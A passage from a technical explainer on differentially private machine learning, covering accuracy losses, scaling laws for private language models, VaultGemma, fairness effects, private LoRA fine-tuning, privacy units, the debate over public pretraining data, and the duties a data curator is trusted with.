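| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made features and a small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide ResNet trained on pixels | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |

On the chest X-rays, a small network using hand-made features scored 78.2% at ε = 1 and 79.7% at ε = 8. The techniques that had raised CIFAR-10 accuracy in 2022 gave mixed results. Training on altered copies of each image usually helped a little on the X-rays but hurt on the retinal images. Larger batches didn't help on the retinal images either, probably because they left too few training steps on the smaller dataset.

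Noise explains only a small part of the shortfall on the retinas. The best published score without privacy is 95.1%, from a model that first learned from public photographs, while the small network in the table reaches only 69.3% with no noise at all. Most of the gap comes from doing without public data and using models that suit private training. (With public data, De and colleagues reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.)

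### Scaling laws for private language models

Language models need far more computing power than these image networks, so developers try to predict the best settings from smaller runs. A scaling law is a fitted rule that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. McKenna and colleagues worked out scaling laws for private training in 2025.

The researchers trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. Each model trained for up to 128,000 steps on sequences of 512 tokens. They tested 18 noise-to-batch ratios, from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) down to 2⁻²³ (about a ten-millionth), each with three learning rates. They smoothed the measured losses so that they always fell with more steps and rose with more noise. They estimated the losses for longer runs with the curve E + A/T^α, fitted separately for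 each model size and noise level, and interpolated between the settings they had tried.

Evaluating a possible run starts with choosing the number of people N, the privacy budget ε, the batch size B and the number of steps T. A privacy accountant gives the noise multiplier σ that these values require. The last step is to look up the predicted loss for the run's model size, T and σ/B.

They also tried to write the loss as a single formula. The version that fitted better is

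loss ≈ E + a/M^0.47 + b/D^0.12 + k · s^0.95 · M^0.07

where M is the number of weights, D is the number of training examples used, and E, a, b and k are constants. The quantity s is the noise-to-batch ratio after an S-shaped transformation: very low noise hardly matters, then the loss rises steeply, and at high noise it levels off. A model with ten times as many weights has a second term about two-thirds smaller, but its noise term is about 17% larger. Size therefore helps less and less, while the penalty for noise keeps growing slowly. McKenna and colleagues relied on interpolation for their main results because they had chosen the S-shaped transformation only for its fit.

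### Why private models are smaller and their batches larger

Training takes about 6 · M · B · S · T arithmetic operations, where S is the number of tokens in a sequence. With a fixed amount of computing power, a curator who wants larger batches must therefore use a smaller model or train for fewer steps.

In ordinary training, batches beyond a certain size are mostly wasted. In private training, they keep reducing the noise for much longer. While batches are a tiny share of the data, the required σ hardly changes as they grow, so doubling B nearly halves σ/B. The benefit ends when σ has risen well above 1. The Gaussian approximation for a whole run then becomes μ ≈ q√T/σ, and since q = B/N,

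σ/B ≈ √T / (μN)

The noise no longer depends on the batch size, so only more people, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee can reduce it further. According to McKenna and colleagues, larger batches start to help less at roughly N√(ε/T) examples. For N = 100 million people, ε = 1 and T = 58,000 steps, that is about 415,000.

Adding computing power also stops helping at some point, which is not the case in ordinary training at the scales people have tried. McKenna and colleagues found that going beyond the amount in the table would bring little benefit. The table also gives the best settings for that amount.

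| People | ε | Operations | Loss | Weights | Batch size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 78,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |

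A loss of 4.62 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1%. At a loss of 1.66, the probability is about 19%.

Training on more people's data can lower the loss as much as weakening the privacy guarantee. With 10 million people and ε = 4, the loss is 2.81. With 1 million people, getting almost the same loss, 2.82, requires ε = 64. In several parts of the results, having ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as making ε sixteen times as large.

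At 10²² operations, the best private model has around 100 million weights, compared with around 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per weight, while the best private ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10. Many combinations of settings come within 1% of the lowest loss, so the curator can favour smaller models, which need less computing power to run. But settings that suit ordinary training do badly in private training, in some cases needing more than a hundred times the computing power to reach the same loss.

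The method assumes that two runs with the same σ/B learn equally well whatever their batch size. McKenna and colleagues tested this and found that, at medium and high noise, their smallest model learned better with small batches than with large ones at the same ratio, which they could not explain. The curves for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were almost identical, which suggests that the assumption is safer at the batch sizes people would use. They studied only one dataset, one kind of model and one task, so the exact numbers may not apply to chatbots.

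### VaultGemma

Google used a revised version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a model trained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), lists the settings.

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | 1 billion |
| Privacy guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
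| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |

The noise-to-batch ratio is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying this by the square root of a billion gives the length of the noise in an averaged gradient, about 0.04C, which is 4% of the length of the longest possible gradient. In the earlier example, with a tenth as many weights and batches of 3,000, the noise was longer than the longest possible gradient.

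The low noise multiplier gives an ε of 2 only because the batches are random and secret. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens from a dataset of 13 trillion, so it used each sequence about four times on average. If an observer knew which four steps had used a sequence, the zCDP formula would give an ε of about 27.

Batches of this size take a lot of computation. Google used 2,048 of its TPU chips, each of which processed 64 rounds of four sequences for every step. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make the batches feasible. Private training is also less stable, and the loss can jump suddenly, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

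VaultGemma's training run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the formula above. That would have been enough to train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights, under the rule of 20 tokens per weight. Comparing VaultGemma with another model of its size therefore misses much of the accuracy lost to privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
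| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 1B is Google's ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The VaultGemma Team concludes that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This is a little generous, since GPT-2 did clearly better on HellaSwag. But some of the gap to Gemma 3 may have nothing to do with privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older design and data of Gemma 2. VaultGemma did worst on general knowledge, where it gave less than a third as many correct answers as Gemma 3.

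To test memorisation, the team gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, with up to 10% of the text changed. They found no matches for VaultGemma and some for every ordinary Gemma model. This agrees with the guarantee, but the test used only ordinary prompts on typical text. An attacker might look for subtler signs that a sequence was in the data, and only the guarantee covers those.

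VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or person. The team cut and joined documents to make these sequences, so a long document can fill several of them. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. For a short document with seven copies, the group formula gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.0009. For someone whose blog fills 200 sequences, ε is 400, which is no protection. The token vocabulary is also outside the guarantee, because VaultGemma shares it with Google's ordinary models.

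No stronger language model pretrained with differential privacy seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

### Rare examples and small groups

The loss of accuracy is uneven, and some of it follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. If only one record contains a fact, and a model trained without that record would have a 1% chance of reproducing the fact, training on the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4% when ε is 2.

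Vitaly Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?* explains why private training can reduce accuracy on new data as well. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, such as an unusual disease or an odd way of writing a digit, that each appear only once or twice. If these kinds together make up a large share of future cases, the most accurate model has to memorise individual examples, which a private model cannot do.

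Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that DP-SGD lowered accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. A model trained without privacy to recognise gender from photographs of faces was already less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and training with DP-SGD widened the gap.

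Clipping and noise both weaken a minority group's influence on training. Suppose a batch holds 95 majority examples with gradients of length 1, and 5 minority examples with gradients of length 10 that point in another direction. Examples that the model still handles badly often have such long gradients. Before clipping, the majority contributes 95 to the sum and the minority 50. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of C = 1 leaves the majority's contribution unchanged but cuts the minority's to 5. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 5, it is as large as the minority's whole contribution but only about a twentieth of the majority's.

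Later researchers disagreed about how unavoidable these unequal losses are. Farrand and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could occur even with slight imbalances in the data and loose privacy guarantees. De Oliveira and colleagues replied, in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, that the comparison depends on tuning. When they chose the best network design separately for private and ordinary training, the differences between groups more often shrank or hardly changed than grew. Berrada and colleagues found in 2023 that private medical image models first trained on public data treated demographic groups at least as equally as ordinary models did.

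Esipova and colleagues (2023) traced most of the unfairness to clipping, which shortens some groups' gradients more than others and so changes the direction of the sum. Their remedy scales all the gradients in a batch by the same factor wherever possible. In the example above, dividing every gradient by 10 would keep the minority's share of the sum at about a third. But the sum would be ten times smaller, so the noise would affect everyone more. A curator can avoid this trade-off by collecting more examples from the minority. No such remedy can help the model learn a fact that appears in only one record, because the privacy guarantee itself limits how much the model can learn from any single record.

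### Made-up facts in language models

VaultGemma's low score on general knowledge raises a related problem, because a language model that has not learned a fact may write a fluent paragraph of false claims where a classifier would only give a wrong label. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asking for the text. A second language model split each result into single claims and checked them against the real article.

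| Correct claims | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Recent articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

Gemma 2 2B is the closest comparison in training data because it was trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma, but it has twice as many weights. The science articles date from after 2020, so they cannot have been in GPT-2's training data, but they were probably in VaultGemma's. VaultGemma still did no better than GPT-2 on them.

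Ramesh and colleagues also gave GPT-J, an existing model, extra training on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On articles about AI products that were new to it, 37.7% of its claims were correct after training without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before the extra training, 32.9% were correct, so at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned no usable facts about these products. The usual measure of a language model's quality, how well it predicts real text, did not reveal the problem, because the private models often did better on it while getting more facts wrong.

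The automatic checker is imperfect, so five graduate students rated claims from 30 of the articles. In the articles the checker scored higher, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model with ε = 16. This suggests the automatic scores understate the difference, though the sample is small.

Part of the explanation may be that private models are less certain about the next word. They spread their probability over more candidates, as an ordinary model does when its randomness setting is raised. But private training on unfamiliar material also changed the order of the candidates, which raising that setting does not do, and sometimes moved wrong words up.

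In the study's last experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass to learn a fact, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them. The privacy guarantee does not require this failure, since it offers no meaningful protection to something that appears in 60 separate records, but the noise obscured the facts anyway.

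The invented facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, too few for the huge batches that make the noise tolerable. A model trained on billions of sequences should be able to learn a fact that makes up a far smaller share of its data, though nobody has yet measured how often the fact must appear.

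## Starting from a model trained on public data

A curator can avoid much of this loss by starting from a model already trained on public data. Someone first trains the model without noise, usually on text or images from the web. The curator then uses DP-SGD to fine-tune it (continue its training) on the sensitive records. The first stage uses none of the privacy budget because it doesn't involve the sensitive records.

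Starting from a model trained on public data can make the private model much more accurate. Networks trained on ImageNet alone recognise about 39% of its photographs at ε = 8. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, cite a network that first learned from 4 billion web images and then reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best ordinary network trained only on ImageNet. They criticise this approach because the people in those web images get no protection.

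### Why fine-tuning loses less accuracy

A pretrained model already has most of the features that a new task needs. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues trained GPT-2 to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, with about 40,000 examples and ε = 8. They used BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale up to 100. The model scored 63.2 when it started from its pretrained weights and 24.2 when it started from random ones. The pretrained model scored 69.5 when fine-tuned without privacy.

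Making the new task resemble the pretraining task helps. To classify film reviews, engineers usually add a new output layer, which must be trained from scratch. Li and colleagues instead had the model fill the gap in "It is ___" after each review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". At ε = 3, this raised the accuracy of a small RoBERTa model from 86.1% to 91.9%.

Fine-tuning also takes few steps. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) trains a model with 4 billion weights to summarise chats. It goes through 14,732 examples three times in batches of 1,024, or about 43 steps, while VaultGemma needed 100,000. By the large-batch approximation σ/B ≈ √T/(μN), this difference in T alone makes the noise about 48 times smaller, without which a dataset of 15,000 chats would be far too small.

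The number of weights matters less than the √p in the length of the noise suggests. The best models trained privately from scratch are much smaller than ordinary ones, but in private fine-tuning, larger models do better. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) found that privacy at ε = 6.8 lowered GPT-2 Medium's score on a text-writing task by 5.1 BLEU points, but lowered the score of the much larger GPT-2 XL by only 4.3.

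A likely reason is that few directions affect the loss. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance w in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by hw²/2. Noise with standard deviation s in every direction therefore raises it, on average, by s²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. If ten directions have curvature 1, the average increase is 5s², and adding a million flat directions doesn't change it. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reached most of its accuracy by adjusting very few numbers, and larger models needed fewer. They did not test this explanation in private training.

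### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits fine-tuning to a few directions by design. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W, of size a × b, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + LR, where L is a × r and R is r × b

The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 4, the curator trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million, which makes the norm of the noise vector about 11 times smaller. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training begins at the pretrained model. DP-SGD works as usual, except that it computes, clips and adds noise to the gradients of L and R only. Yu and colleagues argue that adding noise to all the weights could erase what the model learned in pretraining, while adding it only to L and R leaves most directions of the weight matrix unchanged.

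The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. On the restaurant task at ε = 8, Li and colleagues scored 63.4 with LoRA, which trained 0.15 million parameters, and 63.2 when they trained all 125 million weights. A different method that trained about 10 million parameters scored 49.3. Full fine-tuning had done much worse in an earlier comparison, but Li and colleagues traced this to a bug in that comparison's code.

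LoRA's savings are more certain. Gradients for single examples take little memory, and one copy of the large model can serve many tasks, each with its own small adapter.

The product LR creates a problem of its own. If L picks up noise z₁ and R picks up noise z₂, the adapter becomes

(L + z₁)(R + z₂) = LR + Lz₂ + z₁R + z₁z₂

Freezing R removes two of the three noise terms but limits what the model can learn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and Zhu, 2025) describes this dilemma and proposes a way to update both matrices when several parties train an adapter together. Engineers also multiply the product LR by a scaling factor. For private training, Ramesh and colleagues raised the setting that determines this factor from 32 to 512 instead of using a high learning rate. This strengthens the adapter without adding noise to the gradients, but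 it also magnifies the noise already in L and R.

*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) argues that LoRA is private even without added noise, because its random starting values have the same effect as noisy gradients. Attacks on real models give little reason to rely on this. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack ranks a training text above a text the model was not trained on, where guessing scores 0.5. Against LoRA without noise, the attack scored 0.86 on chats and 1.00 on German Wikipedia text. With noise at ε = 8, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.59.

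### Results since 2021

| Model and task | ε | Privacy unit | With privacy | Without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, whether one sentence follows from another (2021) | 6.7 | sentence pair | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, summaries of chats (2025) | 4 | chat with its summary | 48.7 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, diagnosis codes (2025) | 6 | discharge summary | 30.4 | 52.1 |

The first row gives accuracy, from Yu and colleagues. The second row, from Google DeepMind, gives the word overlap between the model's summaries and human ones. The third row gives F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's assigned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of the true codes that the model finds).

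Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored 34.1, so private training kept about 85% of the improvement. Some of that improvement came from learning the format, since the untuned model ended every answer with a stray marker. The tutorial's code shuffles the chats within a buffer of 2,048 instead of drawing random batches. If its privacy accounting assumes Poisson sampling, the true ε may be above 4.

These results suggest that private fine-tuning teaches a format or a familiar skill more easily than new content. Ramesh and colleagues' GPT-J, which failed to learn new facts, fits this pattern. *DP-SelFT* (Dong, 2026) calls the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning "substantial", even with LoRA. To reduce this gap, Dong first generates private synthetic text, then uses it to select what to train. Because this selection only post-processes the private text, the curator can repeat it any number of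 times without losing more privacy.

### When the privacy unit is a whole person

All three results in the table protect single examples. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), most established software for private training offers only this protection. This matters for real collections of text, where one person may have written many examples. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written 2 of them and the most prolific 5,049.

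Two methods can protect all of one sender's emails. The first keeps at most k emails per sender, runs ordinary DP-SGD and adds enough noise to hide k emails at once. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a batch of people instead of emails. It averages the gradients of a few emails from each person, clips that average to length C and adds noise to the sum over people. One person can then change the sum by at most C, however much they wrote. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to choose how much weight each public dataset should get in training.

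In the large-batch approximation σ/B ≈ √T/(μN), N now counts people instead of emails. The Enron senders wrote 13.2 emails each on average, so the noise in the averaged gradient is about 13 times larger for the same number of steps and the same guarantee. Averaging several emails makes each person's gradient more representative, but it does not reduce this noise.

Capping emails at k adds the same noise if everyone has exactly k. If most people have fewer, capping does worse because the curator adds enough noise for k emails per person but has fewer emails to train on. A higher cap therefore requires more noise, while a lower one discards more text. The table shows the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

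| Emails kept per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 2 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| At most 5 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| At most 10 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

User-wise DP-SGD on randomly chosen passages reached a perplexity of 34.0 at ε = 1 and 29.9 at ε = 8, close to the capped results. With both methods, perplexity stayed far above that of the model trained without privacy. Keeping each sender's longest emails helped slightly.

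An email can reveal information about its recipients, and a cap on emails per sender doesn't protect them. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) lets each example belong to several people and looks for a subset in which nobody appears too often. A simple greedy selection did about as well as more elaborate methods in most of their tests. The curator still has to know whom each example belongs to, which is difficult when a text mentions people by nickname or only describes them.

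### The dispute over public data

Tramèr and colleagues object that data on the web can be both accessible and private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chats with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. When a user called Peter W. types his name, the model completes his phone number. The fine-tuning still satisfies its privacy guarantee, because the number came from GPT-2's pretraining data and not from the chats. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 does output his number, which he once put in a technical report to the government. GPT-2 was also trained on a leaked transcript of a private group chat, whose participants probably didn't know it was online.

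The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha acknowledges this and defines the threat as the extraction of "specific fine-tuning datasets". Tramèr and colleagues worry that people whose details leak from the pretraining data will stop trusting differential privacy in other uses, such as a census.

Yu and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in 2021. They wrote that the pretrained models are public, so any harm to privacy has already happened. This holds for anyone who can download the model and attack it directly. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a new product can still spread the information to people who would never have looked for it. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that pretrains its own model and has never released it.

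A curator could avoid the problem by pretraining on data that people have agreed to share or that contain little about individuals, as Li and colleagues recommended. The curator could also pretrain with differential privacy, as was done for VaultGemma, but would then face the accuracy loss already described.

The second objection is that benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 are a poor test of accuracy on data that resemble nothing on the web. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what cats and aeroplanes look like. OpenAI's CLIP model, trained on web images, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using the CIFAR-10 training set. It therefore has perfect privacy (ε = 0) for that set, and it is more accurate than the model De and colleagues fine-tuned privately, which reached 94.7%. On one set of medical images, however, a large model trained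 on web data scored 59.6%, barely better than guessing between two answers.

However, that model was not fine-tuned on medical images. Tramèr and colleagues themselves point to later work in which private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results. That work did not include a comparison with private training from scratch, so it does not show how much the public images contributed. The results on retinal photographs in the previous section suggest that public images can contribute a lot.

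Similarity between public and private data may also affect leakage. Marek and colleagues report that, at the same ε, attacks work better when the fine-tuning text resembles the pretraining text. At ε = 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 on similar text and 0.73 on dissimilar text. But when they trained only the last layer, attacks worked better on dissimilar text. Some of the scores are also too high to be explained by leakage alone. At ε = 0.1, no attack can average more than about 0.525 if the training texts and the other texts come from the same source, yet some scores reached 0.80. Either the two groups of texts differed in some way besides their use in training, or something in the training or the attack setup was wrong. The link between similarity and leakage therefore needs better evidence.

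### A hospital that fine-tunes on its notes

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) provide a realistic test of these arguments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on 44,778 intensive care discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes.

| Training method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD on the notes | 25.8 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
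| Synthetic notes from a private model | 22.0 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Two private teachers and a student | 21.7 | 28.9 | 33.0 |

Without privacy, the same model scored 52.1. The last method privately trains two larger models on the notes, each with half the privacy budget. One generates synthetic notes, the other labels them with scores for every code, and the small model is trained on the results. At ε = 2, half the budget is too little to train either larger model well.

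The loss is much larger than in the chat summaries, as Tramèr and colleagues would expect for text that is rare on the web. The unfamiliar notes may not be the only cause, because the model is also smaller and assigning codes resembles pretraining less than summarizing does, which hurt accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests.

The worry about pretraining data is less serious here. A model that outputs only diagnosis codes can hardly reveal someone's phone number, and anyone who wants to search Llama for personal details can download the original model. If the hospital built an assistant that writes letters to patients, Peter W.'s complaint would apply in full. Tramèr and colleagues also warned that users of large models must send their data to a cloud service, but this model needs only 4.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the hospital can run it on its own machines.

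The privacy unit is a bigger problem, because the guarantee covers one summary and a returning patient often has several. If the privacy loss is roughly normally distributed, ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ correspond to a μ of about 1.3. For a patient with five summaries, μ would be about 6.5, and in the worst case an attacker could detect the patient's presence with over 99.9% accuracy. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which trains a medical chatbot on conversations between doctors and patients, also protects single examples by default. It acknowledges that hospitals may need to protect whole patients but leaves that to future work.

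Dufour and Duncan's own attacks did no better than guessing against the private models. This result is weak evidence of safety, because the same attacks scored only 0.57 against the model trained without noise.

### How to state the guarantee

A reader can learn little from a single ε, even about the data it covers. *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych's 2026 guest post on Damien Desfontaines's blog, gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. A single (ε, δ) pair can also make the protection look much weaker than it is. Taken alone, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow an attacker guessing who is in the training data to have an error rate of only 0.03% on members and 0.03% on outsiders. The DP-SGD run in the post has this guarantee, but its μ is 1.57, so at least one of the two error rates must be about 22% or more.

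Kulynych therefore recommends publishing μ whenever it describes the mechanism closely. Unlike the approximate formula for DP-SGD, the software he describes calculates a μ that holds for the actual run. A statement that includes μ must still specify which data are and are not covered, the privacy unit, ε and δ. It should also define neighbouring datasets and specify whether the figures include tuning.

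A hospital that repeated Dufour and Duncan's training with random batches could write:

> We fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 44,778 discharge summaries. The training is differentially private with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for adding or removing one summary. The guarantee does not protect all of one patient's summaries together. It also does not cover the text on which Meta trained Llama, the 5,624 other summaries we used to set the thresholds for assigning codes, or any trial runs we made to choose the settings.

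## What the curator is trusted to do and what that trust gains

A privacy statement like the hospital's describes how the curator trained the model, and recipients cannot check most of it by examining the model. Contributors rely on the curator to keep the raw data safe and to carry out every training step according to the assumptions used in the privacy accounting, since otherwise the stated ε is wrong.

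### Seven duties

The table divides this trust into separate duties, with Maria as the contributor.

| Duty | What Maria loses if the curator fails | Would the released model show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect only what people agreed to | Her say over which data the curator holds | Hardly ever |
| Guard the raw data | Everything in her record | No |
| Bound each person's contribution | The limit on her influence, so the noise may not hide her | Sometimes, under a deliberate attack |
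| Sample at random and keep the draw secret | Amplification, which can raise ε more than tenfold | Rarely |
| Add the full noise and keep it secret | Part or all of the guarantee | Perhaps, if there is almost no noise |
| Release nothing computed without noise | Whatever the extra release reveals | No, because the leak is elsewhere |
| Count every run against one budget | A little more privacy with each run | No, because each model looks fine by itself |

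Differential privacy makes it harder to catch a curator that collects too much. Suppose the company promised Maria that it would leave out her messages, then used them anyway. To prove this from the model's behavior, she would have to show that it was trained on her messages, which the guarantee makes difficult. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time can detect a dishonest one at most 14% of the time. A hundred excluded users who pooled their evidence might do better, because the limit for a group is much looser.

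The curator could fail to bound contributions if a bug let through a gradient ten times as long as the clipping norm C. The noise was chosen for gradients no longer than C, so a noise multiplier of 4 would protect the person behind this gradient no better than a multiplier of 0.4. Most people's gradients might still be within the limit, so the bug would harm only people whose data are unusual.

Reducing the noise weakens everyone's privacy guarantee. In the 10,000-step example run, cutting σ from 4 to 1 would raise ε from about 1 to roughly 6. Even the full amount of noise gives no protection against someone who knows its exact values. Computers generate noise from a starting number called a seed, which engineers often fix so that they can repeat a run exactly. Anyone with the seed and the same code can regenerate the noise and subtract it. If two steps use the same noise, an observer who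 sees both noisy sums can also remove it by subtracting one sum from the other.

A curator that protects the model can still leak data through exact statistics it publishes alongside it. Suppose it publishes the exact average age of its 1,000 contributors, 41.300, and a month later the average for 1,001 contributors, 41.321. If Maria is the one who joined, her age is 1,001 × 41.321 − 1,000 × 41.300, or about 62. Exact training losses and intermediate models saved without noise can leak information in a similar way.

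Keeping the total privacy loss within the budget is the easiest duty to neglect, because the total can exceed the budget even when every run is correct. If the company retrains its model each month on the same messages with the settings of the example run, each model has an ε of about 0.94, but the twelve models together have an ε of about 3.8. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found a more extreme case in the software that Apple uses to collect usage data from its customers' computers. The software renewed the privacy budget every day, so the total loss for one device had no upper limit.

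### Honest curators fail too

A dishonest curator can deliberately break the duties that are hardest to check, but a well-meaning curator can harm contributors just as badly.

A hospital may follow every training step correctly and still lose its patients' notes to hackers, who can steal them without using the model. Near and Darais write that organisations must store sensitive data with good security and access controls or not store it at all. The hospital could delete the notes after training without weakening the model's privacy guarantee, but it could then no longer retrain the model, and patients would have to trust that it had deleted every copy.

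A court or government agency may compel the curator to hand over records, whatever the value of ε. Under the local model, the curator would have only randomised data to hand over.

Insiders are a separate problem because they already have access. An employee can break company policy by copying messages, noting down the seed or recording which batches contained Maria's data. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Google engineers Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) examine how a hypothetical insider could get around the privacy guarantee of the company's latest data-collection platform.

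Mistakes are the best-documented way that curators fail this trust. Most of those who shuffled their batches but reported an ε for Poisson sampling seem to have misunderstood the accounting. Near and Darais compare differential privacy to cryptography, which is also easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries. Libraries also have bugs, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) presents a tool that checks for them by running the code on neighbouring datasets as part of ordinary software testing.

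A bug that removes the noise has the same effect on Maria as a lie about it. Publishing the code lets other people find an honest curator's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a dishonest curator from running different code.

### The incentive to use less noise

Adding noise makes the curator's model less accurate and benefits only the contributors, who cannot tell whether the curator added it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* reports on an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise.

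| ε | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 53.5% |
| 4 | 65.8% |
| 8 | 72.2% |
| No privacy | 92.4% |

A company that claimed ε = 2 for a network with 92% accuracy, trained without public data, would attract suspicion. It would attract less if it trained at ε = 8 and claimed ε = 2. This would raise accuracy by 19 percentage points to 72%, which would look like the result of good engineering because De and colleagues' better-tuned network reached 73.5% at ε = 4.

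The same paper lists other ways to cheat. The trainer could clip less strictly, draw larger batches than declared, replace the Gaussian noise with a weaker kind, or protect only some of the steps, and the resulting weights would look like any others.

Honest engineers face a milder version of the problem. A bug that adds too much noise makes the model do badly, so someone looks for the cause, but nobody has much reason to investigate when a bug leaves out some of the noise and the model does better than expected. Bugs that weaken privacy are therefore likely to go unfixed longer than bugs that harm accuracy.

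Companies also have reasons not to cheat. Several employees would usually have to know about it, any of them could report it, and a company caught making false privacy claims could face lawsuits and lose customers. How often companies cheat is unknown. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* calls the concern "not merely hypothetical", but its main example is Apple's system, which is not a training run and may not involve dishonesty.

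### Apple's disabled noise

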